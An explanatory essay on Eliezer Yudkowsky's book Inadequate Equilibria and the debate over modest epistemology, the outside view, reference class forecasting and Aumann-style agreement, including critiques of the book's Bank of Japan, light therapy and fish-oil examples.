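# Inadequate Equilibria and the dispute over modest epistemology and the outside view

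## The book's question and its test cases

*Inadequate Equilibria* (2017) is a short book by the decision theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky about when people can reasonably think they know better than the experts and institutions around them. Its first readers were mostly rationalists (a loose online community that tries to reason well) and effective altruists (people who look for ways to do the most good per dollar). Many of them had taken up a habit that Yudkowsky argues against in the book and calls modest epistemology, or modesty. It means giving one's own reasoning little weight where others disagree, or where people in a similar position are usually wrong.

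The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the Berkeley nonprofit where Yudkowsky works, published the book on 16 November 2017, and it is free to read online. MIRI's *Announcing “Inadequate Equilibria”* (2017) summarises the seven chapters. The first compares modesty with Yudkowsky's approach, the next two explain how a society can neglect obvious improvements, and the fourth turns to everyday decisions. The last three cover how people practise modesty, what is wrong with the theory, and what might cause it. The book isn't about AI, but MIRI counts it among its most important nontechnical publications because it uses the same reasoning to judge which projects look promising. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in *Review of “Inadequate Equilibria,” by Eliezer Yudkowsky*, called the 120-page book a meditation on a question that had obsessed him too.

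### The planning experiments

Some of the appeal of modesty comes from psychological research on how badly people predict their own plans. The inside view means predicting a case by reasoning about its details and causes. The outside view means predicting it from how similar past cases turned out instead. In *Blind Empiricism*, the book's fifth chapter, Yudkowsky (2017) introduces the contrast through work by the psychologists Roger Buehler, Dale Griffin and Michael Ross.

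Researchers asked one group to describe in detail where, when and how they would do their Christmas shopping, and asked a second group only for the date they expected to finish. On average, the first group expected to finish more than a week before Christmas, and the second expected to finish four days before. Both groups finished about three days before, so planning in detail made the forecast less accurate without making people finish sooner.

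In another study, students expected to finish an assignment ten days before the deadline and finished it one day before. *Planning Fallacy*, an earlier Yudkowsky essay on Read the Sequences, says they were Japanese students writing essays. When the researchers asked when they had finished similar work in the past, the students answered "one day before deadline." This study is better evidence for the outside view than the shopping study, because the students remembered the right answer but didn't use it in their predictions. The shoppers who just named a date were less wrong than the planners, but that may only be because they imagined less.

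Yudkowsky accepts all of this. In the earlier essay he warmly recommends the method for projects that broadly resemble a set of previous ones. In the book he complains that people also apply it to questions where nobody can say which past cases are similar, and the discussion turns into what he calls "reference class tennis."

### Efficient, exploitable, adequate

Yudkowsky's alternative begins with an old joke about two economists. One sees a $20 bill on the street, and the other says it can't be real because someone would have picked it up already. This reasoning is silly on a quiet street, but it is good reasoning about a bill that has lain on the floor of Grand Central Station for hours. Yudkowsky wants a way to tell when such reasoning holds.

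A price is *efficient*, relative to some observer, if that observer can't predict the average direction of its next move. An efficient price can still move a lot. Suppose a stock has a 30% chance of rising by $10, a 20% chance of falling by $15 and a 50% chance of staying where it is. The expected gain is 0.3 × $10 = $3 and the expected loss is 0.2 × $15 = $3, so the expected change is zero. Yudkowsky's model case is the short-term price of a heavily traded stock such as Microsoft's. Funds pay people with physics doctorates large sums to look for errors in it, and whoever finds one gets rich by trading on it, which also corrects the price. Yudkowsky is as modest as anybody about such prices, and if he thinks he sees a mistake in one, he concludes that he is wrong.

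A system is *exploitable* if an individual could profit from correcting its errors. A house on sale for far less than it will soon fetch is exploitable because anyone with enough money can buy it, so such houses don't last long. An overpriced house isn't exploitable, which Yudkowsky illustrates with an imaginary town called Boomville. It has 10,000 houses for sale, 20,000 fools who think that prices can only rise, and 10,000 hedge fund managers who expect a crash. If the houses were shares, the managers would sell them short, which means borrowing them, selling them, and buying them back more cheaply later. Their selling would bring the price down today. But houses can't be sold short, so the fools outbid one another and the price stays too high. The managers can only decline to buy, so they can't profit from knowing that the market is inefficient.

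Fees can have the same effect. At one point in the 2016 US presidential race, Hillary Clinton's implied chance of winning was 60% on the betting site PredictIt and 80% on the larger BetFair. A Clinton share on PredictIt and a Trump share on BetFair would together have cost 80 cents and paid a dollar whoever won. But PredictIt took 10% of profits and 5% of withdrawals and capped each bet at $850, and American law barred Yudkowsky from BetFair. He estimated that buying the Clinton shares would earn him about $30 in expectation after tax. The gap persisted because closing it wasn't worth anyone's time.

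*Adequacy* is about goals other than money. A system is inadequate if it fails to make cheap, valuable improvements toward a goal people care about. If medicine has already taken every obvious opportunity to save 10,000 lives for $100,000, Yudkowsky would call it adequate at that price, even if it has other flaws.

An inadequate system can be as hard to beat as the stock market, because the people inside it are competing fiercely for something other than the good it could do. In the book's toy model, researchers chase citations and funders chase prestige, so a project that would save many lives but bring neither citations nor prestige goes undone. A single altruist can't change this, because the project needs both a researcher and a funder. Scott Alexander, reviewing the book on his blog at the time, Slate Star Codex, described it as a theodicy for markets, an attempt to explain why the invisible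 hand leaves so much evil in the world.

Yudkowsky sorts the causes of inadequacy under three heads:

- The people who make a decision may gain nothing from making it well.
- They may have no reliable way of learning what somebody else already knows.
- Everyone may be making their best move given what everyone else is doing, so that no one can leave a bad equilibrium alone. (Buyers use the classified-ads site Craigslist because the sellers are there, and the sellers because the buyers are, even if a better site exists.)

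### The Bank of Japan

In early 2013, a friend read a draft in which Yudkowsky called Japan's monetary policy deranged. He thought the central bank was creating too little money, which was costing the country trillions of dollars in lost growth. The friend asked how he could know that, given that Japan had an ageing population and heavily regulated markets, and the bank employed professional economists.

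He replied that he hadn't worked it out himself. He had read economists who blogged, chiefly Scott Sumner, watched whose predictions came true, and followed the arguments as best he could. The theory of incentives also gave him no reason to expect the bank to be right. Its governors received no bonus if the economy grew. Investors who saw the mistake had already allowed for it in share prices, and no outsider could make a fortune by correcting it.

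Under a new governor, Haruhiko Kuroda, and pressure from the prime minister, Shinzo Abe, the bank then set out to double the money supply. This looked like a test, and the book reports that real growth (growth adjusted for inflation) was 2.3% immediately afterwards, "where the previous trend was for falling RGDP."

The second half of that is wrong. Matthew Barnett, in *Noting an error in Inadequate Equilibria* (2023), checked the official figures and found that Japan's real GDP had not been falling, apart from the recession after the 2008 financial crisis. It grew by about 2% in 2013, and Barnett saw no clear change in trend after Kuroda arrived. Hausman and Wieland (2015), two economists who assessed the policy at the time, put annual growth from the end of 2012 to mid-2015 at 0.9%. They found that the bank had weakened the yen and raised share prices, with muted effects on the rest of the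 economy. Inflation stayed well below the bank's 2% target, largely, they thought, because the public didn't quite believe in the target. Barnett writes that there was no substantial, sustained inflation until 2022.

One defence is that the bank never loosened enough. If the policy was supposed to work by raising inflation, and inflation barely rose, then Japan never fully tried it. That may be right, but it would mean that the book's success story was never properly tested. Sumner, responding to Barnett, maintained that the policy had helped, citing the stock market and very low unemployment, and noted that a slowdown in the working-age population was dragging on growth. He also thought that "trillions of dollars" was excessive.

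So Yudkowsky seems to have picked a respectable side, and Barnett doesn't think the bank was wrong to print more money either. But Yudkowsky's claim was too large, and the evidence that was supposed to confirm it hasn't held up. Both problems are awkward for a book about how far an amateur can trust his reading of an expert dispute, because Yudkowsky may have chosen the right economist and then misread the results.

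### A hundred and thirty light bulbs

Yudkowsky's wife, Brienne, had severe seasonal affective disorder, a depression that returns each winter. The standard treatment is to sit in front of a bright light box, but an hour a day had done nothing for her. Spending part of the winter in sunny Chile had worked, so Yudkowsky reasoned that the next thing to try was more light. He searched the internet for anyone who had tested this, found no one, and hung 130 LED bulbs around their home for about $600. Brienne's symptoms mostly went away in the first winter. They partly returned in the second, which she spent under fewer lights.

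Yudkowsky took the lack of published studies as a sign that nobody had looked into the idea, because he doubted that medical researchers investigate such ideas thoroughly. A more modest reasoner would have concluded that it doesn't work. After the book appeared, readers pointed to an online account, which his search had missed, by someone who had already tried much the same thing. One reader recalled proposing very bright lights five years earlier on LessWrong, the rationalists' main forum, in a thread where Yudkowsky had commented. These were not clinical studies, so they don't contradict his guess about medicine, but they show that the idea was less neglected than he thought.

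In 2022 Julia Sandkühler and colleagues published a small randomised trial in which 62 patients spent either at least six hours a day in a very brightly lit room at home or half an hour a day in front of a standard light box. After four weeks, both groups had improved considerably, and by similar amounts. Whole-room light therefore looks like a reasonable treatment, but it hasn't been shown to work better than the box for the average patient. The result is only loosely relevant to people like Brienne, for whom the box does nothing. Yudkowsky had said that he would be moderately surprised if the lights worked reliably, but that they were worth trying for severe cases that resist other treatment. That forecast has held up well. Trying the lights was also cheap and carried little risk, so one can approve of it without settling anything about experts.

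### Fat for newborns

Some babies can't digest food and need nutrition through a vein. For decades the standard American mixture took its fat from soybean oil, and many of the babies developed liver disease. Yudkowsky blames a formula designed when doctors thought of "fat" as one substance. According to the book, soybean oil is rich in omega-6 fats and lacks the omega-3 fat that babies need, and the fix was to match the fats in breast milk. He cites a trial in which 3 of 42 babies given fish oil died and 1 needed a liver transplant, compared with 12 deaths and 6 transplants among 49 given soybean oil. Yet as late as 2012 only one American hospital, Boston Children's, could supply the fish-oil version, and selling it across state lines was illegal.

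Later events have supported the book on its main medical point. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved Omegaven, the fish-oil product, in 2018. Kathleen Gura, the Boston pharmacist who did most to bring that about, and her colleagues later compared 189 children on fish oil with 73 on soybean oil. Cholestasis (the blocked bile flow that marks the disease) cleared up in 65% of the fish-oil group and 16% of the soybean-oil group, according to gutsandgrowth's *parenteral nutrition the scar remains* (2021). The soybean-oil group came from earlier records, so better care in later years may explain some of the difference, but the difference is very large.

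The chemistry is more complicated than the book suggests. Rochling (2021), in *Intravenous Lipid Emulsions in the Prevention and Treatment of Liver Disease*, regards the fat as a well-established contributing cause, among several. Other possible causes are soybean oil's plant sterols, which the review *Nutrition in Necrotizing Enterocolitis and Following Intestinal Resection* links to liver inflammation, and the size of the dose. In one group of children, cutting the soybean fat from 3 grams per kilogram a day to 1 gram reduced cholestasis, though later studies suggested this only slows the disease.

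Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist, had repeated the story as an indictment of the FDA, but when he checked it in Astral Codex Ten's *Details Of The Infant Fish Oil Story*, he found that the agency had helped. In 2002, when Gura asked to import Omegaven for a child with a soy allergy, the FDA agreed within 48 hours. It kept granting exemptions to the Boston hospital, and in 2006 it helped pay for a small randomised trial. Funding bodies turned down almost 20 of the team's proposals, often remarking that everyone knew the fats weren't the problem. The manufacturer, Fresenius, saw little profit in a cheap product for a rare disease and didn't apply for approval until 2012. Large trials never happened, partly because the Boston doctors refused to put babies in a control group where they expected them to die.

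Alexander still blames the system, because approval costs so much that nobody had a reason to seek it, and because the FDA's decision came 14 years after the first baby with liver disease recovered on fish oil. The evidence was public before that decision, and he notes in Astral Codex Ten's *contra drum on the fish oil story* that NBC covered the unapproved drug in 2013.

The corrected history fits Yudkowsky's theory better than his own version does. Hardly anyone in it acted badly. The company had no profit to gain, the journals wanted bigger studies, the funders wouldn't pay for them, and no single doctor could fix more than one of these problems at a time.

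### What a reader may hope for

Near the end of the fourth chapter, Yudkowsky says a person should expect to substantially improve on what civilization knows, after years of work, between zero and two times in a lifetime. He says a few people manage more, but anyone who counts more than ten such occasions is a crackpot. His own example is his work on decision theory, which others soon improved.

About once a year, a person might spend a few weeks reading and testing, and combine existing unorthodox ideas into something that beats the best available answer, though only for that person. The light bulbs were an attempt of this kind, and so was a meal-replacement drink that Yudkowsky designed to control his weight, though the drink failed.

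Much more often, Yudkowsky thinks, a reader can pick the right side in an existing dispute between experts, provided they can follow the arguments and there are strong signs of who is reasoning well. His main example is the dispute over the Bank of Japan's monetary policy. He compares picking a side to guessing which of four runners will win a fifty-kilometre race, rather than winning it yourself. This is the claim the economist Robin Hanson objects to, and it matters most in practice because small daily decisions are supposed to rest on it.

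Yudkowsky offers these rates from experience, without a tally of hits and misses, and he says he cherry-picked both the bank and light bulb examples. The book records some misses. He once endorsed the journalist Gary Taubes's theories about obesity, and later came to think he had been badly wrong. After reading attacks on string theory, he also bet $25 at even odds that physicists would never find the Higgs boson. Experiments had already ruled out 90% of the range where it could be, but physicists later found it in the remaining 10%.

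## Yudkowsky's case against modesty and the outside view

Yudkowsky accepts that students predict when they will finish their homework more accurately by recalling when they finished the last assignment than by planning the next one. But he thinks the reason this works doesn't hold for most of the questions on which people invoke the outside view.

### Draws from the same barrel

In *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter*, Yudkowsky (2010) imagines a forecaster with records of well over a hundred homework assignments. Students repeatedly expected to finish eight to ten days before the deadline but finished one or two days before it. In another 121 cases, asking students to picture the details only made them more optimistic. A new student finished the last three assignments one, one and two days early and plans to finish the next one eight days early. The forecaster predicts one day early,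 and offers a bet when the student starts explaining why this time will be different.

The forecaster can reasonably refuse to listen to the student here. Yudkowsky compares the forecast to drawing one more ball from a barrel that has already yielded many similar balls. There are many past cases, they resemble the new one as closely as they resemble each other, and roughly the same forces produced them all. The records also show that the student's planning is worth little, so the forecaster is entitled to stop gathering arguments.

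Nobody has a record of earlier cases of self-improving AI (an AI that redesigns itself, then uses its improved abilities on the next redesign) from which to forecast the next one. The experiments showing that people forecast better when they ignore the details were about essays and Christmas shopping, and nobody has shown the same for self-improving AI. Yudkowsky complains that people who apply the outside view to AI also treat it as permission to stop arguing. To make the point, he asks how anyone knows that further arguments about AI would only make an estimate worse, and gives the homework records again as a mock answer.

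Sometimes an inside view works very well. In his 2008 dialogue *The Outside View's Domain*, Yudkowsky points out that the engineers who first landed a craft on the Moon had no earlier landings to average. They knew precisely how the parts behaved, and worked out which of countless arrangements of metal and fuel would get there. Many questions have neither a set of similar past cases nor well-understood parts. On those, he thinks an inside view can support at most a tentative conclusion, and only when the considerations are extremely lopsided.

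### Reference class tennis

Yudkowsky was making this argument before he had a name for it. In October 2005, in a post to the futurist mailing list extropy-chat titled *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts*, Hanson asked whether people overestimate technical change because they imagine how an innovation will come about instead of looking at how long similar ones took. Yudkowsky (2005) replied in the same thread that no past situation was similar enough to the arrival of AI for such a comparison, and that people who use analogies tend to choose them after deciding on the answer.

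Hanson thought this far too strict. He suggested collecting the occasions on which somebody predicted an event supposedly unlike anything before it, and counting how often the event happened. Yudkowsky answered that whoever proposes that class already has a good idea of what the count will show, and asked why one shouldn't instead use predictions about technology, or predictions by people whose names end in N. He wanted reference classes to be obvious before anyone has an answer in mind, but he declined to define "obvious" because he thought people would argue their way around the definition. That may be wise, but it doesn't help two people who find different classes obvious.

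Yudkowsky named the problem four years later, in a comment on a LessWrong post. In *Contrarianism and reference class forecasting*, a user called taw (2009) asked which reference class climate science belongs to. If it is mainstream science, one should trust it. If it is highly politicised science, one should trust it much less, and if it is one more scientific prediction of doom, hardly at all. taw normally favoured the outside view but saw no clear way to choose. Another user gave the example of a bear, which is both a land mammal (mostly harmless) and a carnivorous predator (mostly not). Yudkowsky commented that a remarkable number of disputes between would-be rationalists "end in a game of reference class tennis." He suspected that people get their intuitions from mental processes they can't inspect, then try to share them by pointing to cases that look similar.

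Yudkowsky's 2010 post works through a game with three players. Its subject is the singularity, by which he usually means explosive growth in machine intelligence. taw had classed the singularity with beliefs in the coming of a new world, good or evil, and put the historical success rate of such beliefs at 0%.

Hanson classed the Singularity with past jumps in economic growth. In IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*, he says world output doubled about every 900 years for most of the past seven millennia, and has doubled about every 15 years since industry took hold. In the figures Yudkowsky quotes, the human population doubled every 230,000 years before farming, and before that, animal brains doubled in size every 34 million years. Each new mode of growth was roughly 60 to 270 times as fast as the one before. Dividing 15 years by those factors gives a next doubling time of three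 weeks to three months. Hanson's own estimate was shorter, at one to two weeks.

Yudkowsky's class, if he had to play, would be the biggest changes in how the world produces well-designed things. It has two earlier members, the origin of life and the point at which humans began designing things that evolution hadn't. From these he would conclude that anyone who expects things to go on much as before will end up "looking pathetically overconservative." (A 2025 LessWrong post, *You Are Moving Out Of Your Reference Class*, borrows the phrase for people planning careers around today's AI.)

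The historical data can't settle the dispute, because all three sides could have their facts right and still disagree about which facts matter. Yudkowsky notes that the right comparison will be clear only afterwards. If one AI races ahead of everyone, people will compare it to the origin of life. If the whole economy speeds up, they will compare it to the invention of farming, and if nothing happens, to the apocalypse in the Book of Daniel. A 0% success rate isn't decisive either, since flying machines had one until the Wright brothers. One of taw's readers suggested using only the cases that belong to every proposed class. That is sensible when the question is about a bear, but the three classes here have no past case in common.

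So Yudkowsky prefers to stop comparing and reason about causes, accepting that his predictions will be vague. *The Weak Inside View*, another of his 2008 posts, applies this approach to Moore's law, the long-running trend for computing power to double every couple of years. Human engineers keep the trend going. If minds that think a million times faster took over the engineering, progress ought to speed up, though he won't say by how much. He would extend the trend for a few years, but he distrusts extending it past a change in what produces it.

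A reader replied that computers already help to design chips, and that this has only kept the doubling time steady, because each generation of chips is harder to design than the last. This good objection also supports Yudkowsky's case for arguing about causes. They now disagree about whether designers speed up faster than the problems get harder, which they can investigate, unlike the question of whether AI is "really" like farming.

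But the weak inside view had little or no track record. Yudkowsky admitted he struggled to think of a historical case where it had clashed with a simple extrapolation. When taw asked for evidence that it beats chance, Hanson was sceptical too, and suggested collecting old forecasts to see which methods had done best.

Hanson also objected to the 2010 post. He said it was unfair to accuse him of trying to end the discussion, since he had spent far more time than most people on Yudkowsky's arguments and had done much more than extend his growth curves. Yudkowsky conceded that Hanson didn't usually try to end discussion, but maintained that he had done so in the growth-curve post. Hanson thought that inside and outside views differ by degree, and that what matters is how well grounded one's abstractions are. He wanted to see the track record of people who had reasoned with terms like "self-improving".

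By the time he wrote the book, Yudkowsky worried less about debates than about people who had stopped thinking about causes at all. The chapter *Blind Empiricism* describes an effective altruist who founded a company that made "snowshoes" and didn't expect it to outgrow the average company in a related industry, "flippers" (Yudkowsky disguised both products). Yudkowsky asked how many people who used existing snowshoes would be better off with the new kind, and the founder thought that sounded like fantasy. But people used snowshoes quite differently from flippers, so the flipper average was weak evidence of how many snowshoes the founder could sell. The story shows how someone can rely on an average instead of asking who will buy the product, but it doesn't show that Yudkowsky's advice was good, and he warns that his retelling is biased.

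### Rule M

A modest person applies the outside view to themselves. They estimate their own reliability from the record of similar people, as the forecaster did for the student, and ignore their reasons for thinking they are different.

In the book's sixth chapter, Yudkowsky states the modest position as Rule M. People can hold a very broad belief, such as "I reason better than most people," for different reasons. One person trusts the Bible, another trusts the words of Muhammad, and a third uses Bayes's rule, the formula for revising a degree of belief in light of evidence. Most of them also think they are unlike the others. Under Rule M, each of them must adopt the average error rate of everyone who holds the broad belief, not the error rate of people who share their particular reasons.

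Suppose a hundred people consider themselves excellent judges. Ten have trained hard and are right 80% of the time, and the other ninety are right 40% of the time. Their average accuracy is 0.1 × 80% + 0.9 × 40% = 44%. Rule M ignores the difference between the two groups. Under Rule M, all hundred should expect to be right 44% of the time, although the ten who trained should expect 80%.

Standard probability theory forbids ignoring relevant evidence. Yudkowsky cites the physicist E. T. Jaynes, who held that a reasoner must use all the available evidence and may not drop a fact because it supports an unwelcome conclusion. Someone who knows Bayes's rule should therefore estimate P(accurate | knows Bayes's rule), the chance of being accurate given that knowledge, rather than P(accurate). Modest people often appeal to Robert Aumann's proof that ideal reasoners who start from the same assumptions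 can't knowingly go on disagreeing. Yudkowsky replies that such reasoners agree because each follows the evidence, without trying to agree.

He then draws out what Rule M would imply. He once pressed a man with modest leanings to formalise his view, and the man suggested that everyone has a black box that emits opinions. The boxes were handed out at random, so nobody may assume that theirs is better than average. Yudkowsky asked why the man didn't believe in God, since most people do and averaging the boxes might give a credence of 80%. "No," the man replied. "Just no." Anyone who gives that answer is trusting their own judgment about when to defer. Counting only the experts doesn't help, because an atheist will count the US National Academy of Sciences and a believer will count priests.

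Another example is the first AI that really is far more intelligent than any human. Many people in psychiatric wards have believed this of themselves, and all of them were wrong. The AI remembers engineers building and training it, but the patients also have detailed stories about their origins. Under Rule M, the AI must disregard its memories and conclude that it is a psychiatric patient.

The last example is about dreaming. Dreamers usually think they are awake. If about a third of the moments in which people believe themselves awake are in fact dreams, then under Rule M you should think there is about a one in three chance that you are asleep right now. (The fraction is surely too high, since people don't dream all night, but a smaller one would be nearly as absurd.) Yudkowsky answers that "when you are awake, you know you are awake." A dreamer's failure to tell the difference is no reason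 for you to ignore what you see.

The dreaming argument works because being awake really is different from dreaming, and a person who is awake can tell the difference. It is much less clear that good reasoning is like that. The ten trained judges can claim their 80% only if they can tell that they are among the ten, and some of the other ninety will be just as sure that they are. Yudkowsky also had to write Rule M himself, because modest people had never formalised their view, so the rule's absurd results count against them only if he has described their view correctly. He does show that nobody can follow the rule everywhere, and that a modest person needs some account of when it applies.

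### What if a crackpot said the same?

Someone once asked Yudkowsky, "But then what do you say to the Republican?" The worry is that if Yudkowsky may overrule experts whenever he judges that they are doing badly, so may people whose judgment he thinks is terrible.

Yudkowsky answers with Flon's law, a programmers' saying that no language will ever make it even slightly difficult to write bad code. Someone who designs a language mainly to stop bad programmers will fail, and will probably make it worse for good ones. Yudkowsky thinks the same applies to advice on how to reason, because a crackpot can misuse any principle or just ignore the call for modesty. A principle that holds back careful people to restrain crackpots therefore gains nothing. This is persuasive about crackpots, but Flon's law doesn't rule out protecting careful people from their own mistakes, which they may also want.

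Yudkowsky says he would start taking modesty very seriously if somebody produced a sound formal theory of it and modest people went on to outperform him and others.

### Deference to Anna Salamon

Yudkowsky's own advice is fairly ordinary. He tells readers to spend most of their time on the question itself, such as Japanese interest rates or the fats in a baby's drip, and less than half on who is reliable. They should make predictions before they see the results, so that they can find out when their theory is wrong. They should also judge themselves as they would judge anyone else, so that if they made excuses last Tuesday, they expect to make them this Tuesday. When they have strong evidence that a particular person is better at judging who is right, they should defer to that person more than their own judgment suggests.

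He learned the last part from a colleague, Anna Salamon, who later ran the Center for Applied Rationality, a nonprofit that teaches reasoning skills. They were working on a lesson about sunk costs, the money or effort that people have already spent and can't recover but still let sway their decisions. Yudkowsky wanted to write a careful script that local LessWrong groups could use. Salamon wanted to find some volunteers, improvise a session and see what happened. He explained why he thought an improvised failure would teach them nothing. She understood his reasons but still disagreed, and he went ahead with the script. It took two months and was, by his standards, a miserable failure.

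Yudkowsky was surprised that he had weighed Salamon's judgment against his own, with all the arguments in view, and had still trusted the wrong person. Learning only that she knew more about something than he did wouldn't have surprised him. He concluded that his meta-rationality, his skill at judging how reliable his own and other people's thinking is, was no better than hers. Since then he has hesitated to disagree with her, especially once she has heard his arguments. He extends a similar courtesy to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who saw the importance of making AI safe three years before he did. Yudkowsky doubts that studying AIs that only answer questions is useful, but he reconsiders every so often because Bostrom thinks it might be.

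Yudkowsky adds that the usual forms of modesty would have given the wrong answer. There was no majority to follow, and an outsider would have backed him because he had the more impressive record of teaching rationality. These points are fair, but a rule of moving halfway towards any capable colleague's view would have served him better than what he did, and it wouldn't have taken two months to learn. His method also requires a clear failure to learn from, which a reader who disagrees with a central bank will rarely get.

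### Hero licences

Yudkowsky waits until the book's last chapter to discuss why people like modesty, because he thinks it is bad form to psychoanalyse a view before arguing that it is wrong. He offers two explanations.

One is anxious underconfidence, a fear of failing that is out of proportion to the consequences of failure. Yudkowsky describes someone who liked physics but was training as a nurse because nursing felt certain. Another person wanted a job at a startup and thought they might need three months of programming practice first, when they could have tried one interview. Yudkowsky treats this reluctance to try a quick, low-risk test as the telltale sign of anxious underconfidence. He says that about 90% of the advice on confidence he gives in person is to be more confident.

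The other is status regulation, an urge to slap down people who claim more standing than they have. Yudkowsky says he lacks this urge and took years to see that merely attempting something important can provoke it in others. His evidence is that people who invoke the outside view often accuse others of overconfidence and almost never of underconfidence, although underconfidence is just as much a mistake. This is suggestive at best, because psychologists have found a great deal of overconfidence, and people might warn against it more often for that reason, without caring about status.

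*Hero Licensing* (Yudkowsky, 2017), a supplement to the book, turns this into an imaginary conversation set in 2010. Yudkowsky has begun *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, a fan fiction novel meant to show readers what thinking rationally feels like. A masked stranger from 2014 describes its future success, which includes becoming the most reviewed of more than 500,000 Harry Potter stories on FanFiction.Net. Asked for the chance of doing at least that well, the younger Yudkowsky says 10%. Pat Modesto, a fan fiction enthusiast, is appalled and says 0.1% would be generous.

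Pat estimates that 90% of the 500,000 stories are rubbish and 90% of the rest are uninspired, which leaves 5,000. If Yudkowsky makes the top tenth of those, he is one of 500 contenders, which Pat doubles to 1,000 to allow for other sites. Yudkowsky gets his figure by imagining bets. He would gladly back the story at 20 to 1 and would be nervous about betting against it at 4 to 1, so he picks odds of 9 to 1 against, near the geometric mean of the two (√(20 × 4) ≈ 9).

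Pat then has Yudkowsky name what the book's success depends on, and multiplies 80% for keeping up his enthusiasm, 50% for writing fast enough, 25% for getting the story in his head onto the page and 50% for learning as he goes. The result is 5%, which doesn't yet account for whether readers will like the book. Yudkowsky replies that these factors depend on one another, and that the book could succeed even if one of them failed. He adds that anyone can make any project look hopeless by listing more steps. When Pat asks what he has already written that justifies 10%, Yudkowsky calls this "demanding to see my hero license."

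A passer-by, Maude Stevens, claims to be the true voice of the outside view. Pat has been arguing that Yudkowsky could more easily contribute to AI alignment (getting an AI smarter than people to do what they want) than write the top fan fiction, because hardly anyone works on alignment. Maude finds this ridiculous because she counts everyone in machine learning as competition. The stranger explains that Pat knows the hierarchy of fan fiction and Maude feels the prestige of saving the world, so each has picked the reference class that protects the hierarchy they care about.

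The dialogue is a clever illustration, but Yudkowsky wrote all of it, most of it in 2014, when he knew the book had succeeded. The 10% is his later reconstruction of what he would have said, and the stranger mentions the risk of hindsight bias. A real forecast from 2010 would have been much better evidence, ideally alongside forecasts for his projects that failed.

Yudkowsky isn't comfortable with this kind of argument either. In the book he wonders whether the friend who defended the Bank of Japan had simply been deferring to a powerful institution, then says that writing the paragraph left a bad taste in his mouth. He thinks people who disagree should mostly bet instead, and mentions that this friend later won hundreds of dollars from him in a bet on whether an AI would reach a benchmark by a set date.

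## The case for modesty

Both sides of the dispute accept Aumann's theorem, but they draw opposite lessons from it.

### What Aumann proved

*Agreeing to Disagree* (Aumann 1976) considers two people with the same *prior*, meaning they would hold the same credences (degrees of belief, from 0 to 1) if they had the same information. Each then learns something different and forms a credence in some claim. Aumann proved that if the two credences are common knowledge, they must be equal. Common knowledge means that both people know both credences, each knows that the other knows them, each knows that the other knows that, and so on without end.

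The proof is short. Suppose it is common knowledge that Anna's credence is 0.3. Then her credence is 0.3 in every situation that the common knowledge leaves open, whatever her private reasons. Someone who had only the common knowledge would average over those situations and also arrive at 0.3. The same reasoning applies to Ben's credence. Because Anna and Ben share a prior, the common knowledge alone can support only one credence, so theirs must match.

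Two people can know each other's credences and still disagree, as in this version of Aumann's example. A machine picks a number from 1 to 4 at random, and the claim is that it picked 1 or 4. Anna learns only whether the number is in the lower or the upper pair, and Ben learns only whether it is 4. The machine picks 1, so Anna's credence is 1/2 and Ben's is 1/3. Each can work out the other's credence, but they still differ because Ben can't tell whether Anna knows his. If the number were 3, she couldn't rule out 4, in which case Ben would be certain of the claim. If Ben says "one third" aloud and Anna answers "one half", he can rule out 3, because with a 3 his answer would have shown her that the claim was false. His credence then rises to 1/2, the same as hers.

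Real people are not much like Anna and Ben, but the economists Tyler Cowen and Robin Hanson (2004) argue in *Are Disagreements Honest?* that similar results hold for people who are only fairly sure of each other's opinions, or who don't know every logical truth. The results even hold for people full of biases, so long as some rational part of the mind corrects for those biases, as a chief executive might correct reports from unreliable staff. Honest disputants therefore shouldn't be able to predict which way they will differ next. If John says a car is six years old and Mary then says three, Mary shouldn't be able to foresee that John's next guess will be above three, though in an ordinary argument she usually can.

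Cowen and Hanson's argument depends on the shared prior, because without it two people could disagree for ever if each started out believing that they reason better than others. Cowen and Hanson suspect that most of us do start out this way. They call the resulting disagreements dishonest, because we criticise other people for the same habit. They call a person who avoids it meta-rational, and tried to estimate how many such people there could be. If one in ten thousand of the world's two million academics were meta-rational, and every academic had a thousand long conversations, about ten pairs of meta-rational academics should have found each other and stopped disagreeing. Cowen and Hanson knew of no such pairs, apart from cult-like or fan-like relationships, and concluded that nobody has much reason to think they are meta-rational.

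Yudkowsky agrees that when two trusted peers understand each other fully and still differ, at least one of them has made a mistake, but he thinks that with most people he can tell who made it. The theorem can't settle this because it doesn't identify who is at fault. Lederman (2014) points out in *People with Common Priors Can Agree to Disagree* that the theorem also requires common knowledge of which prior the two people share and of the fact that each revises it by the standard rule. He shows that weakening either of these assumptions, or either of two others, lets people with the same prior rationally disagree. So the theorem makes persistent disagreement suspicious, but a modest person needs some other argument for giving way.

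### Adam, Beatrice and the oak tree

Gregory Lewis, an effective altruist who was studying catastrophic biological risks, published *In defence of epistemic modesty* in October 2017, a few weeks before Yudkowsky's book came out. He defends a very strong form of modesty. He thinks that on almost any question, your own conviction should count for no more than that of one other epistemic peer, someone as well informed and as good at reasoning about the question as you are. Where other people know more than you, he thinks you should mostly believe what they believe. Philosophers call views of this kind *conciliationism*.

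Lewis imagines two peers, Adam and Beatrice, who disagree about whether a tree is an oak. Each knows all the other's reasons, but Adam's credence is still 0.8 and Beatrice's is still 0.4. An outsider who knew nothing about trees would have no reason to favour either of them, and would say 0.6. Lewis argues that Adam and Beatrice should say 0.6 too. Adam may find the shape of the leaves more convincing than Beatrice does, but he is as likely to be missing something as she is. His credence of 0.8 already reflects what he thinks of the leaves, so he would count them twice if he moved back towards it because of them.

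More peers should help further. When people guess how many sweets are in a jar, the average usually beats nearly all the individual guesses, because errors in opposite directions cancel out. If the errors are independent and typically the same size, averaging n guesses divides the typical error by √n, so ten guesses cut it to about a third and a hundred to a tenth.

Both arguments depend on how the people came by their opinions. Suppose two peers start with no leaning either way, see entirely separate evidence, and each arrive at 0.7. Each person's evidence favours the claim by 7 to 3, so the combined odds are 49 to 9, a credence of about 0.84. Averaging would leave them at 0.7, the same as with one person's evidence. Lewis himself gives a starker example, from the computer scientist Hal Finney. Two coins land heads, and two people each see a different coin. Both put the chance of two heads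 at 1/2. Once they hear each other's answers, both should be certain, since anyone who had seen tails would have said zero.

Lewis concedes in a note that straight averaging "doesn't quite work", and expects a better rule to give roughly the same results, but often it won't. He says that Adam and Beatrice should settle on the midpoint even if they never discuss the tree and only hear each other's credences. But if they started with no leaning either way and had looked at separate evidence, the right answer would be about 0.73. Still, these cases count more against averaging than against modesty, because in all of them the two people end up at the same number and neither gives a credence extra weight just because it is their own.

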